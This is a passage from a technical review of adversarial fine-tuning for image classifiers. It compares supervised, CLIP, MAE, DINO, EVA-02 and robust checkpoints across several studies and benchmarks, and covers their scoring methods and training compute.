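| LoRA | 4.72 | 84.1 | 45.1 |
| FullLoRA | 4.85 | 87.2 | 47.0 |
| Normalisation layers only | 0.04 | 35.6 | 21.0 |
| Patch embedding only | 0.04 | 41.1 | 15.1 |

FullLoRA froze about 95% of the network, yet its robust accuracy was only 1.3 points lower than with full adversarial fine-tuning, and its clean accuracy was more than four points higher. The same network reached 98.7% clean accuracy after ordinary training, so its survival ratio was 0.84 with full adversarial fine-tuning and 0.88 with FullLoRA. Updating only the normalisation layers or only the patch embedding, which turns image patches into features, worked badly. A standard checkpoint evidently needs changes throughout the network, but the changes can be small.

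FullLoRA also worked on datasets with more classes. Under AutoAttack, it reached 25.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 27.5% for full fine-tuning, and 20.8% on the 200-class TinyImageNet, compared with 22.1%. Both datasets have 500 training pictures per class, nearly nine times as many as Caltech256 had in Hua and colleagues' experiments. Yuan and colleagues did not test CLIP or a dataset with so few pictures per class, where freezing may still be a serious handicap.

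### How necessary a robust checkpoint was

The robust checkpoint beat the standard ones in every comparison by Hua and colleagues, but its lead varied. The next table shows robust accuracy with full fine-tuning, and the robust checkpoint's best result with any method. Full fine-tuning was always the best method for the supervised checkpoints.

| Network and dataset | Supervised start, full fine-tuning | Robust start, full fine-tuning | Robust start, best method |
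|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 56.3 (LoRA) |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 51.8 | 59.1 | 59.1 (full fine-tuning) |
| ViT-B, Caltech256 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 48.2 (linear probing) |
| Swin-B, Caltech256 | 34.8 | 49.1 | 54.5 (linear probing) |

With full fine-tuning of the ViT-B on CIFAR-10, the supervised checkpoint's robust accuracy was only 1.2 points below the robust checkpoint's, and its clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower, so a robust checkpoint hardly seems necessary there. On Caltech256 the robust checkpoint had a large advantage, especially with linear probing, which was the worst method for standard checkpoints. Freezing the pretrained weights helps a robust checkpoint because it preserves features that already resist attack. Even a linear probe trained without attacks gave the robust ViT-B 32.7% robust accuracy on Caltech256.

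The paper addressed a narrower question than its reputation suggests, namely whether methods that update few weights need a robust checkpoint. It accepted earlier findings that a standard checkpoint can become robust through adversarial fine-tuning, and it recommended full fine-tuning for people without a robust checkpoint.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) had already called robust pretraining "indispensable to downstream robustness" in *TWINS*. The paper is mainly about preserving a pretrained network's robustness, but it also compares three starting points for a ResNet-50. They used classic adversarial training at 8/255 on Caltech256 and on datasets of bird species and dog breeds, for 60 epochs from the pretrained checkpoints and 120 from random weights. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under ten-step PGD.

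| Starting point (ResNet-50) | Caltech256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 49.0 / 31.8 | 12.4 / 3.7 | 7.3 / 3.6 |
| Supervised ImageNet | 64.7 / 39.9 | 53.3 / 19.7 | 42.0 / 13.3 |
| Robust ImageNet | 75.9 / 48.4 | 65.7 / 26.6 | 60.1 / 19.8 |

The robust checkpoint had the highest robust accuracy, by 6.5 to 8.5 points. But the standard checkpoint was 8 to 16 points more robust than random weights, with half the training. On birds and dogs, then, most of the robust checkpoint's advantage over random weights came from ordinary pretraining. "Indispensable" is too strong a word for these results, which cover only one architecture and one pretraining objective.

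These results also make the Caltech256 results of Hua and colleagues look less general. Ziquan Liu and colleagues' standard ResNet-50, an older and smaller network, reached 39.9% robust accuracy, while Hua and colleagues' standard ViT-B reached 25.9% and their Swin-B 34.8%. Liu and colleagues trained on 90% of Caltech256, almost twice as many images as Hua and colleagues used, and for 20 more epochs. The extra data and longer training may have helped more than a newer architecture would have.

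*AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2024) reports that a larger ε during pretraining improves the results, which is milder than the claim above, for which it is often cited. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 checkpoints pretrained at different values of ε, including zero (standard pretraining), and used 8/255 for both fine-tuning and testing. Their fine-tuning methods included TRADES and their own method, AutoLoRa, which sends clean images through a temporary LoRA branch so that the clean and adversarial parts of the loss do not update the main network in conflicting directions. AutoLoRa also adjusts the learning rate automatically.

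On CIFAR-100, the standard checkpoint reached 13.3% robust accuracy with TRADES and 27.2% with AutoLoRa. A robust checkpoint pretrained at 4/255 reached 30.1% and 32.7%. Switching from TRADES to AutoLoRa reduced the robust checkpoint's lead from 16.8 points to 5.5. On a dataset of textures, the switch did not reduce the lead. The standard checkpoint scored 7.2% with TRADES and 9.6% with AutoLoRa, while the robust one scored 23.5% and 27.3%.

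The TRADES comparison probably favours the robust checkpoint. Xilie Xu and colleagues took their TRADES settings from *TWINS*, which chose them by grid search on a robust checkpoint. They also found that the learning rate matters a great deal. When they raised the initial rate from 0.001 to 0.03 on CIFAR-100, the accuracy of TRADES from a robust checkpoint fell from 24.1% to 18.3% under AutoAttack.

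### The perturbation size and the search for settings

The CLIP results may also depend on which learning rates were tried. Hua and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, by performance on held-out pictures. For full fine-tuning, they tried base learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.005. When they later developed their own method for robust checkpoints, they extended the range down to 0.00001, and the best rate for the dog breeds was 0.00005, below the original range. They did not extend the search for CLIP. The supplement lists the chosen settings for each dataset but has no separate entry for CLIP, so readers cannot tell whether its best rate was at the lower edge of the range. If CLIP, unlike the supervised checkpoint, needed a rate below 0.0001, this search would have missed it.

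The perturbation size was also unusually large for Caltech256. Hua and colleagues used 8/255 throughout their comparison of CLIP with supervised pretraining, but they describe 4/255 as the conventional choice for high-resolution datasets and used it when they tested their robust-checkpoint models on Caltech256 with AutoAttack.

The same ε is also a harsher test on Caltech256 than on CIFAR-10, because CIFAR-10's small images give an attacker far fewer pixel values to change. The images are enlarged to fit the network only after the attack, so the difference remains. CLIP did worst in the setting that combined this stronger attack with the fewest training images per class. With only two datasets, the experiment cannot show which of these caused the collapse, or whether CLIP would also have trailed at 4/255.

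## Forty checkpoints compared on six small datasets

Hua and colleagues tested CLIP on one architecture, with two datasets and one loss. In August 2025, Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues published a much broader comparison, *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. They adversarially fine-tuned 40 checkpoints on six datasets with two losses, and searched for good settings separately for each combination. They conclude that supervised pretraining works best when there is enough compute to fine-tune the whole network for 50 epochs. But among networks with the same architecture, the best CLIP and supervised checkpoints scored close to each other, and on a ViT, which one scored higher depended on the loss.

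### The design

The checkpoints span 19 architectures and have about 5 million to 90 million weights. Twenty come from one round of supervised training and six from two rounds, usually on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k. Five are robust checkpoints. Three are CLIP-style networks, and two more had CLIP-style training followed by supervised training on ImageNet. Heuillet and colleagues class the other four (MAE, DINO and two sizes of EVA-02) as self-supervised on images alone, and they did not include SimCLR or MoCo.

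All six datasets are small, and some have very few pictures of each class.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 102 | 1,020 | 10 |
| Land use, from satellite pictures | 21 | 1,428 | 68 |
| Pet breeds | 37 | 3,128 | 85 |
| Aircraft models | 100 | 3,334 | 33 |
| Caltech101, everyday objects | 101 | 5,899 | 58 |
| Car models | 196 | 6,922 | 35 |

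Training ran for 50 epochs and used ten-step APGD at 4/255, with either classic adversarial training or TRADES. Fifty epochs is a short run on datasets of this size. With batches of 1,042 images, an epoch on flowers is a single update, so the whole run has about 50 updates, compared with about 350 on cars.

The researchers fixed the TRADES setting β at 1, because classic training has no such setting and tuning it would have given TRADES an extra advantage. The TRADES code's instructions, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, allow values from 1 to 10, so a β of 1 favours clean accuracy.

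Each configuration had 140 minutes on one GPU to search for its settings. The search covered separate learning rates and weight decays for the pretrained layers and the new classifier, and whether to lower the learning rates during training. One 50-epoch run on the cars dataset needs about 3.8 million forward and backward passes, at eleven per image per epoch, so the GPU would have to make about 450 passes per second to finish even one run in that time. The search method also stops unpromising trials early, which may disadvantage checkpoints that learn slowly at first.

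Heuillet and colleagues then measured accuracy under five conditions:

- Unmodified images.
- Attacks that change no pixel value by more than 4/255, the limit used in training.
- Attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 2.
- Attacks that limit the sum of all the absolute changes to 75, which is enough to turn 75 values from black to white.
- Common corruptions such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, at medium strength.

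The researchers used AutoAttack, but they seem to have rotated through its four attacks, applying only one to each test image. Normally, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. If three of the attacks each left a network with 40% accuracy and the fourth left it with 70%, rotation would give an average of 47.5%, while the usual rule would give at most 40%. The robust accuracies behind the scores are therefore probably higher than ordinary AutoAttack would give. Comparisons within the benchmark still make sense because every checkpoint had the same test.

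### The sum score and the Borda score

Six datasets and five conditions give 30 accuracies for each configuration, meaning a checkpoint and a loss. The sum score adds them up:

$$S(i) = \sum_{d=1}^{6}\sum_{z=1}^{5} a_{i,d}(z)$$

Here a is the accuracy, between 0 and 1, of configuration i on dataset d under condition z. The maximum score is 30, and dividing a score by 30 gives the average accuracy. A score of 15 therefore means an average accuracy of 50%, and a difference of 0.3 between two configurations' scores means a difference of one percentage point in average accuracy.

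The Borda score uses only the configurations' ranks. In each of the 30 tests, a configuration ranked r-th out of m earns m − r points. A small example with three classifiers and three tests shows how the two scores can produce different rankings.

| Classifier | Clean | First attack | Second attack | Sum score | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.70 | 4 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 5 |
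| C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0 |

A earns two points to B's one on clean images, but B earns two to A's one under each attack. A has the higher sum because of its large lead on clean images, while B has the higher Borda score because it wins more of the tests. With 80 configurations and no ties, a configuration that won all 30 tests would have a Borda score of 2,370. The highest actual score was 2,281, an average finish of about fourth place.

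Neither score measures adversarial robustness alone. If a network has 90% accuracy on a dataset's clean images, 80% on corrupted ones and 20% under each of the three kinds of attack, that dataset adds 2.30 to its sum score. A network with 65%, 54% and 37% gets the same 2.30, although it is almost twice as accurate under attack. Heuillet and colleagues wanted to measure general reliability, and this mixture is reasonable for that purpose, but it is less useful for deciding which checkpoint resists attacks best.

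### ViT-B against ConvNeXt-B

A ConvNeXt-B with supervised ImageNet-21k pretraining came first on both scores when fine-tuned with TRADES. Most of the other high-ranking checkpoints were also large networks with some convolution, so comparisons across architectures are weak evidence about the pretraining objective. The benchmark includes enough versions of ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B to compare pretraining methods within each, and their sum scores are below.

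| Pretraining | ViT-B, TRADES | ViT-B, classic | ConvNeXt-B, TRADES | ConvNeXt-B, classic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 12.50 | 11.31 | 16.42 | 14.39 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 9.20 | 8.74 | 19.79 | 15.99 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k then 1k | 7.77 | 7.51 | 17.02 | 15.13 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 12.83 | 8.55 | 19.40 | 15.42 |
| CLIP, LAION-Aesthetics | – | – | 18.24 | 14.51 |
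| CLIP on LAION-2B, then ImageNet | 15.24 | 5.82 | 14.63 | 9.76 |
| MAE, ImageNet-1k | 10.92 | 10.65 | – | – |
| DINO, ImageNet-1k | 5.33 | 6.64 | – | – |
| Robust, ImageNet-1k | 9.28 | 7.74 | 16.63 | 13.77 |

Six kinds of pretraining are available for both networks. The ConvNeXt-B scored higher with all six under classic training and with five under TRADES. Its average lead was about 6 on the sum score, or some 20 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the pretraining rarely raises the score that much. With TRADES, for example, the best and worst ConvNeXt-B checkpoints differ by 5.2.

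On the ViT-B the range is 9.9, so anyone who has to use a plain ViT still has good reason to choose the checkpoint carefully, but changing architecture can bring a larger and more reliable gain. The much smaller CoaT, which mixes convolution with attention and has under 10 million weights, scored 15.83 with TRADES after ordinary ImageNet-1k supervision, higher than any ViT-B in the benchmark.

Heuillet and colleagues describe this as an advantage of convolution over attention, but their Swin-B results suggest otherwise. The Swin-B also uses attention, and after supervised training on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k, it scored 18.05 with TRADES and 16.77 with classic training. The ConvNeXt-B pretrained on the same sequence of datasets scored 17.02 and 15.13, and the two networks' Borda scores are almost identical. The ViT-B scored less than 8 after that sequence. The weakness seems to belong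 to the plain ViT, which lacks the built-in assumptions about images that a ConvNeXt or a Swin has and can learn little to replace them from a dataset with ten pictures per class.

Public checkpoints of different architectures were also trained with different recipes, so some of the gap may come from the training. Recipe differences could explain a large part of the 10.6 difference between the two ImageNet-21k checkpoints, since the ImageNet-1k versions differ by only 3.9.

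### The loss changes the order of CLIP and supervised ViTs

With classic training, the supervised ImageNet-1k ViT-B beat CLIP by 2.75 on the sum score, or about 9 percentage points of accuracy. Hua and colleagues had found the same order with the same loss and twice the perturbation size. With TRADES, CLIP led by 0.33, or about one percentage point. Its lead was clearer in the Borda scores, at 1,439 to 1,267, so it finished nearly six places higher in an average test.

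CLIP moved up because it gained much more from TRADES than the supervised checkpoint did. Replacing classic training with TRADES raised the score of the CLIP ViT-B by 4.3 and that of the version with further ImageNet training by 9.4. No other ViT-B gained more than 1.6, and DINO lost 1.3. Heuillet and colleagues report that the two losses are equivalent on average for attention-based networks, but that average doesn't show the large effect for CLIP. Every ConvNeXt-B checkpoint gained between 1.9 and 4.9 from TRADES, and the CLIP checkpoints were again among those that gained most.

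TRADES may help because the network can begin to learn the task from clean pictures before the penalty for changing its predictions under attack grows. That penalty starts close to zero because the new final layer has random weights and gives every class a similar probability, whether or not the picture has been attacked. Nearly all of the early loss therefore comes from ordinary cross-entropy on clean pictures. Classic training has no loss term for clean pictures, so the network has to learn the classes from attacked ones, on which the features of a standard checkpoint are unreliable. This fits the general advantage of TRADES, but it does not explain why MAE and the supervised ViTs gained so little.

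The scoring also favours TRADES at this setting, because clean images and common corruptions make up two fifths of the sum score and a β of 1 puts relatively little weight on adversarial robustness. The CLIP ViT-B may have gained mainly clean accuracy. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison of CLIP and supervised ViTs at a higher β.

Heuillet and colleagues call the high rank of the CLIP ConvNeXt surprising, given Hua and colleagues' results, and point out that earlier work had tested CLIP only on attention-based networks. The architecture explains a large part of the difference. With classic training, CLIP scored 8.55 on the ViT-B and 15.42 on the ConvNeXt-B, where it beat the supervised ImageNet-1k checkpoint by 1.0. CLIP scored below ImageNet-1k supervision only on the ViT with classic training, and above it in the other three comparisons.

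### More ImageNet training before the attack

Two of the checkpoints are CLIP models that were then trained on ImageNet with supervision. With TRADES, the additional training raised the ViT-B's score by 2.4, making it the best ViT-B in the benchmark, but lowered the ConvNeXt-B's by 4.8. The ViT-B trained on ImageNet-1k only, while the ConvNeXt-B trained first on a 12,000-class selection from the larger ImageNet collection and then on ImageNet-1k, with heavier augmentation according to its file name. The opposite results could come from the different training recipes as easily as from the architectures.

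With classic training, the additional ImageNet step lowered the ViT-B's score by 2.7 and the ConvNeXt-B's by 5.7. So whether the step helps the ViT-B depends on the loss, and a plain CLIP checkpoint was the better start in three of four comparisons. In ordinary image classification, by contrast, supervised training after CLIP is a common way to raise accuracy.

Supervised checkpoints show a similar pattern. After ImageNet-21k pretraining, further training on ImageNet-1k lowered the TRADES score by 2.8 for the ConvNeXt-B and 1.4 for the ViT-B, but raised it by 1.4 for the smaller ConvNeXt-T. The losses may occur because the last round specialises the features for 1,000 classes, few of which are aircraft or satellite scenes, but the benchmark does not test this explanation.

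Pretraining on more labelled images had opposite effects on the two large networks. Moving from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k raised the ConvNeXt-B's score by 3.4 with TRADES and lowered the ViT-B's by 3.3. When Singh and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet itself, the larger dataset made almost no difference. The ConvNeXt-B result suggests that a wider range of pretraining classes may matter more when the downstream dataset is small and unlike ImageNet-1k, but the ViT-B result does not support this. The ViT-B checkpoint may have been poor, or the short search may have found poor settings for it.

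### MAE and DINO on the same images

Three of the ViT-B checkpoints (supervised, MAE and DINO) were pretrained on ImageNet-1k alone. They also share an architecture and patch size, so they give the cleanest comparison of objectives in the benchmark. The supervised checkpoint came first with both losses. MAE scored 1.6 lower with TRADES (about 5 percentage points) and 0.7 lower with classic training (about 2 percentage points).

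On full ImageNet, Xu and colleagues had found the opposite, with an MAE ViT-S ahead of a supervised one on both clean and robust accuracy. One likely reason is the amount of fine-tuning data. An MAE's last layers have to change a lot for recognition, and 100 epochs on ImageNet train them far more than 50 epochs on a few thousand images. Heuillet and colleagues also searched only for a single learning rate shared by all the pretrained layers, while Xu and colleagues used layer-by-layer rates.

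MAE was also the second least sensitive of the ViT-B checkpoints to the choice of loss, behind the one with two rounds of supervised training. It beat CLIP by 2.1 with classic training but trailed it by 1.9 with TRADES, so which of the two is the better start for a ViT-B also depends on the loss.

DINO's scores are so low that they probably reflect failed training on several datasets. With TRADES, it averaged 18% accuracy across conditions that include unmodified images, far below what DINO features usually achieve. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues showed that another method, label-free fine-tuning, can make DINO's features robust. Heuillet and colleagues did not train a network from random weights, so there is no way to tell whether the DINO checkpoint helped at all on their six datasets. They also did not run ordinary fine-tuning, so there is no baseline for a survival ratio.

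### EVA-02 learned from CLIP

The base-size EVA-02 scored 17.60 with TRADES, 2.4 above the best ViT-B and 6.7 above MAE. Heuillet and colleagues classify it, like MAE and DINO, as self-supervised on images alone. If that classification is right, masked pretraining without labels or captions can produce one of the best starting points.

In *EVA-02* (2023), the network is given the visible patches of a picture and predicts features, rather than pixels, for the hidden ones. The target features come from EVA-CLIP, a much larger network that was trained to match images with text and has about a billion weights in its image network. EVA-CLIP builds on a model from *EVA* (2022), which was pretrained to predict the original CLIP's features for hidden patches.

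Captions therefore shaped EVA-02's features indirectly, through two steps, even though EVA-02 itself was trained only on the images in ImageNet-21k. Its score is better evidence for CLIP-style features than for masked autoencoding. It also suggests that a network can gain useful features from CLIP without being trained on billions of captioned images. Counting EVA-02, seven of the 40 checkpoints derive from CLIP, and they have three of the seven highest Borda scores.

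It is unclear how much of EVA-02's advantage over MAE comes from its prediction target, because EVA-02 also had about ten times as many pretraining images, uses smaller patches (14 by 14 pixels), and has a different layer design. A more controlled test would be to pretrain the same ViT-B twice on the same images, once to predict pixels and once to predict CLIP features.

The smaller EVA-02 did badly, scoring 8.37 with TRADES and 5.50 with classic training. DeiT-tiny, a supervised ViT of similar size, scored 11.27 and 7.61. Pretraining a very small network to predict CLIP features evidently doesn't guarantee a good starting point.

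Heuillet and colleagues report that self-supervised checkpoints improve by 80% from medium to large size, compared with 43% for supervised ones. The 80% does not measure the effect of size, because neither checkpoint in their medium self-supervised group meets the benchmark's own definition of medium, which is 25 to 30 million weights. One is DINO's ViT-B, which is as large as the ViT-Bs in the large group, and the other is the small EVA-02, which has 6 million weights according to *EVA-02*.

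### The robust checkpoints as a yardstick

The robust and standard supervised ConvNeXt-B checkpoints were both pretrained on ImageNet-1k. After 50 epochs of TRADES, the robust one was ahead by only 0.2, and after classic training it was behind by 0.6, so adversarial pretraining brought no clear benefit. Robust checkpoints did lead when Heuillet and colleagues cut fine-tuning to five epochs or trained only the final layer.

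The robust ViT-B scored lower than its standard counterpart with both losses. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Hua and colleagues and of Ngnawé and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Heuillet's. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned a robust ViT-B from another source with classic training at 4/255. On aircraft, it reached 63.0% clean and 43.3% robust accuracy, compared with 6.4% and 2.8% for the standard supervised ViT-B. The low score in the larger benchmark therefore probably reflects the particular checkpoint or its settings, and is not good evidence that robust pretraining fails on ViTs.

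Heuillet and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning a robust checkpoint with a different loss from its pretraining loss, because the best robust configuration on five of the six datasets had switched losses. All five robust checkpoints had classic adversarial pretraining, so switching always meant moving to TRADES, which also did better for most standard checkpoints. Six coin tosses would give five or more heads about 11% of the time.

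### Separate clean and robust accuracies

The sum scores don't show whether CLIP's deficit with classic training was in clean accuracy, robust accuracy or both. Ngnawé and colleagues reported clean and robust accuracy separately for several of the same checkpoints after 50 epochs of classic training at 4/255. They trained with a seven-step attack and tested with ten-step APGD. Two of their five datasets, aircraft and cars, are also in the larger benchmark, with the same training and test splits. The others are Caltech256, bird species and dog breeds. The table gives the average accuracies from their study over the five datasets, in percent, next to the sum scores for classic training.

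| Checkpoint | Clean | Robust | Sum score in the larger benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, supervised, ImageNet-21k then 1k | 61.1 | 37.6 | 15.13 |
| Swin-B, supervised, ImageNet-21k then 1k | 56.4 | 32.1 | 16.77 |
| ViT-B, supervised, ImageNet-1k | 37.3 | 16.9 | 11.31 |
| ResNet-50, supervised, ImageNet-1k | 37.3 | 17.0 | 7.89 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | 24.1 | 14.4 | 15.42 |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 12.7 | 5.7 | 8.55 |

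CLIP was behind on both clean and robust accuracy, and the two measures ranked the checkpoints in nearly the same order. The CLIP models had mostly failed to learn the tasks, rather than gaining on one measure at the expense of the other. On cars, the CLIP ViT-B classified 4.9% of unmodified test images correctly, and the CLIP ConvNeXt-B classified 2.8%.

In the larger benchmark, the CLIP ConvNeXt-B was level with the ConvNeXt-B that had two rounds of supervised training, but here it has less than half that model's accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Both benchmarks used the same loss, perturbation size and number of epochs. The different datasets could explain some of the change, but probably not all of it. If the CLIP ConvNeXt-B had done as badly on aircraft and cars in the larger benchmark as it did here, it would have needed to average about 76% on the other four datasets, across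 all five conditions, to reach its total of 15.42.

Differences in how the studies searched for training settings are a more likely cause. Ngnawé and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per configuration, on faster GPUs, and chose the settings with the best clean accuracy. Heuillet and colleagues allowed 140 minutes, chose settings by adversarial loss, and let the pretrained layers and the classifier have different learning rates. A new classifier usually needs large steps, but large steps can damage pretrained features, so separate rates could matter a great deal for an easily damaged checkpoint. If so, CLIP's low scores in the smaller study, and perhaps the low scores Hua and colleagues reported, came partly from the settings.

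None of these separate accuracies are for TRADES, under which CLIP did best. Whether its gain there was in robust accuracy remains open.

### Whether supervised pretraining is best

The case for supervised pretraining rests mainly on the three highest Borda scores, which all belong to supervised checkpoints. But 26 of the 40 checkpoints had standard supervised training, while three had only CLIP-style training, so supervised pretraining had more chances to produce the top score.

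Averages by category give a different order. With TRADES, the mean Borda score is about 1,833 for the three CLIP checkpoints, 1,614 for the two with further ImageNet training, 1,582 for the six with two rounds of supervised training, and 1,174 for the 20 with one round. This comparison is no fairer, because seven of those 20 are very small networks, while all three CLIP checkpoints are large and two are ConvNeXts.

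The most closely matched comparison is between the ConvNeXt-B checkpoints. With TRADES, the ImageNet-21k supervised checkpoint had a sum score of 19.79 and CLIP had 19.40, a difference of 1.3 percentage points in average accuracy. The gap in Borda score was wider, at 2,281 to 2,067, so the supervised checkpoint finished about seven places higher in a typical test. CLIP must have led by a much larger margin in a few tests to keep its sum score close.

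The choice of test images adds some uncertainty. Each test set has 1,000 pictures, except for land use, which has 420. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of one result is about 1.6 percentage points, or 2.4 for land use. All five conditions use the same pictures, so their errors may be correlated. The sum score, which adds up 30 results, has a standard error of about 0.10 if the errors in the five conditions are independent and 0.21 if they are perfectly correlated. A lead of 0.39 is therefore between one and three standard errors of the difference between two scores.

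Differences between training runs are probably a larger source of error, and the benchmark has only one run per configuration. Some results look like accidents. With classic training, ConvNeXt-T scored 14.19 from ImageNet-1k and 13.12 from ImageNet-21k, but only 8.97 from the checkpoint trained on both. With TRADES, that checkpoint was the best of the three. If one unlucky run or search can lower the sum score by 4 or 5, a lead of 0.39 is almost no evidence of which objective is better.

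The two leading ConvNeXts also lack comparable pretraining data, and two CLIP checkpoints in the benchmark show how much the choice of images alone can matter. These checkpoints share an architecture and, judging by their file names, the same batch size and length of training. One was trained on LAION-2B and the other on LAION-Aesthetics, which contains images that a model had rated as attractive. The LAION-Aesthetics checkpoint scored 1.2 lower with TRADES, about three times the gap between CLIP and ImageNet-21k supervision.

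There is even less evidence on self-supervision without captions. With EVA-02 counted in the CLIP family, only MAE and DINO remain, each with a single checkpoint on the plain ViT, the architecture that did worst overall. Testing a masked autoencoder on a ConvNeXt-B, or any label-free checkpoint on a Swin-B, would show whether they ranked low because of the objective or the architecture.

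## How much fine-tuning each starting point needs

Most of the rankings so far come from runs of 40 to 100 epochs. Not everyone can train for that long, and a checkpoint that leads after 50 epochs may be far behind after five.

### What an adversarial run costs

Training on N pictures for E epochs with a K-step attack takes

$$E \times N \times (K+1)$$

forward and backward passes, counting the update itself as one. With a ten-step attack on the 1.28 million pictures of ImageNet-1k, this gives:

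| Run | Passes, millions | Ordinary epochs with as many passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 70 | 55 |
| Fine-tuning, 50 epochs | 704 | 550 |
| Random weights, 300 epochs | 4,224 | 3,300 |

The number of attack steps matters as much as the number of epochs. Fifty epochs with a two-step attack take 192 million passes, about the same as 14 epochs with a ten-step attack.

Wall-clock time grows slightly more slowly than the number of passes. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, timed 40 epochs of fine-tuning a Swin transformer on Caltech256.

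| What training updates | No attack | One-step attack | Seven-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 2.3 hours | 3.8 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Final layer only | 0.7 hours | 2.3 hours | 12.0 hours |

When all the weights were trained, the seven-step attack multiplied the training time by 6.0, less than the 8 expected if each attack step took as long as an ordinary update. A rough model explains the difference. A backward pass carries the gradient back through the layers and computes a gradient for every weight, and each of these takes about as much compute as the forward pass. If a forward pass is one unit of compute, an ordinary update takes three. An attack step takes two, because it needs the gradient for the picture but not for the weights. For K attack steps, the ratio is (2K + 3)/3, which is 5.7 for seven steps and 7.7 for ten.

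Freezing the network saves little in adversarial fine-tuning because the attack still has to send gradients through the whole network. Under the same model, a linear probe with a seven-step attack needs 15 units instead of 17. Without an attack, it needs only the forward pass, which takes one unit instead of three. Zhao and Bagchi's times agree, since freezing saved only 11% with an attack and 69% without one.

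Updating only a small share of the weights does not always reduce computation. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) trains only the weights with the largest gradients under attack. Starting from a supervised ImageNet-1k ViT-B, the method updated 3.6% of the weights and beat full adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 under all four attacks tested. It saves memory but does as many calculations as full fine-tuning, because each backward pass still computes the full gradient.

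Using fewer attack steps saves much more. Across several datasets, Zhao and Bagchi found that a one-step attack cut training time to about a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points at 4/255 and 1.4 points at 8/255, but their Swin started from a robust checkpoint. One-step training can fail through catastrophic overfitting, and they saw this happen to a ResNet-50 that started from random weights. There is little evidence for standard checkpoints, though one-step fine-tuning did work from a standard MAE checkpoint in the MIMIR experiments on ImageNet.

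### Who pays for pretraining

Pretraining compute varies even more than fine-tuning compute. CLIP's original training went through 400 million images 32 times, or 12.8 billion image views in all. MAE's usual 800 epochs on ImageNet-1k come to about one billion, and the encoder processes only a quarter of each image.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) adversarially fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder for two epochs on ImageNet with a ten-step attack. They estimated that this took about 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain CLIP. Counting passes gives a similar share, with 28 million for fine-tuning and 12.8 billion for pretraining. On a dataset as small as cars, 50 epochs would take about 0.03% of the pretraining compute.

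Anyone who downloads a pretrained checkpoint needs compute only for fine-tuning, and CLIP takes no more compute to fine-tune than MAE or a supervised network of the same design. Pretraining compute matters to people whose images are so unlike public ones that they have to pretrain their own model. For them, CLIP's result would have to justify using much more compute, and they would also need captions.

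### A ten-epoch recipe from 2020

In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) made an early case that a short run of adversarial fine-tuning is enough. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs without attacks, then adversarially fine-tuned it for ten epochs. For ImageNet, they started from a downloaded ResNet-50 with ordinary pretraining.

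Their learning rate starts low, rises over the first few epochs and then falls quickly. The low start is meant to keep the network from forgetting what it learned from clean images, and the quick fall leaves less time for robust overfitting. To test the effect of the quick fall, they fine-tuned one pretrained ResNet-18 with six schedules that differed only in how long the learning rate stayed at each level. Longer plateaus raised robust accuracy on the training images but lowered both clean and robust accuracy on the test images.

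In the table, robust accuracy is under 20-step PGD, at 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 2/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Robust | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Full adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.8 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ten-epoch fine-tuning | 88.2 | 51.7 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Full adversarial training | 62 | 20.5 | about 83 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ten-epoch fine-tuning | 68.2 | 23.3 | 8 |
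| ImageNet | Full adversarial training | 68.0 | 45.0 | about 280 |
| ImageNet | Ten-epoch fine-tuning | 69.5 | 43.0 | 32 |

The CIFAR-10 gain of 5.9 points probably overstates the benefit of fine-tuning, because the baseline is again the 2017 result of Mądry and colleagues, from a slightly different network. On CIFAR-100, where the compared results use the same network, the gain is 2.8 points. On ImageNet, the short run lost two points of robust accuracy.

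The eight hours cannot include the ordinary pretraining, which took about 12.5 hours for this network. Adding it reduces the time saving on CIFAR-100 from a factor of ten to a factor of four. Jeddi and colleagues also list a faster way to train from random weights, which reuses attacks from earlier epochs. It reached 51.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in just over two hours, although with a larger network and perhaps on different hardware.

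They repeated the ImageNet run with a ResNet-50 pretrained on about a billion extra images, most of them without reliable labels. After the same ten epochs, it reached 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy, 5.0 and 7.5 points higher than the ordinary ResNet-50. Singh and colleagues later found almost no benefit from ImageNet-21k pretraining after 50 epochs at 4/255. Better pretraining may help more when fine-tuning is short or the perturbations are small, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

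### Five epochs on small datasets

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* repeated its comparison of forty checkpoints with five epochs of full fine-tuning. The datasets are so small that this meant only five updates on flowers and 35 on cars. The optimiser, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so after five updates at a rate of 0.001, few weights have moved by more than 0.005.

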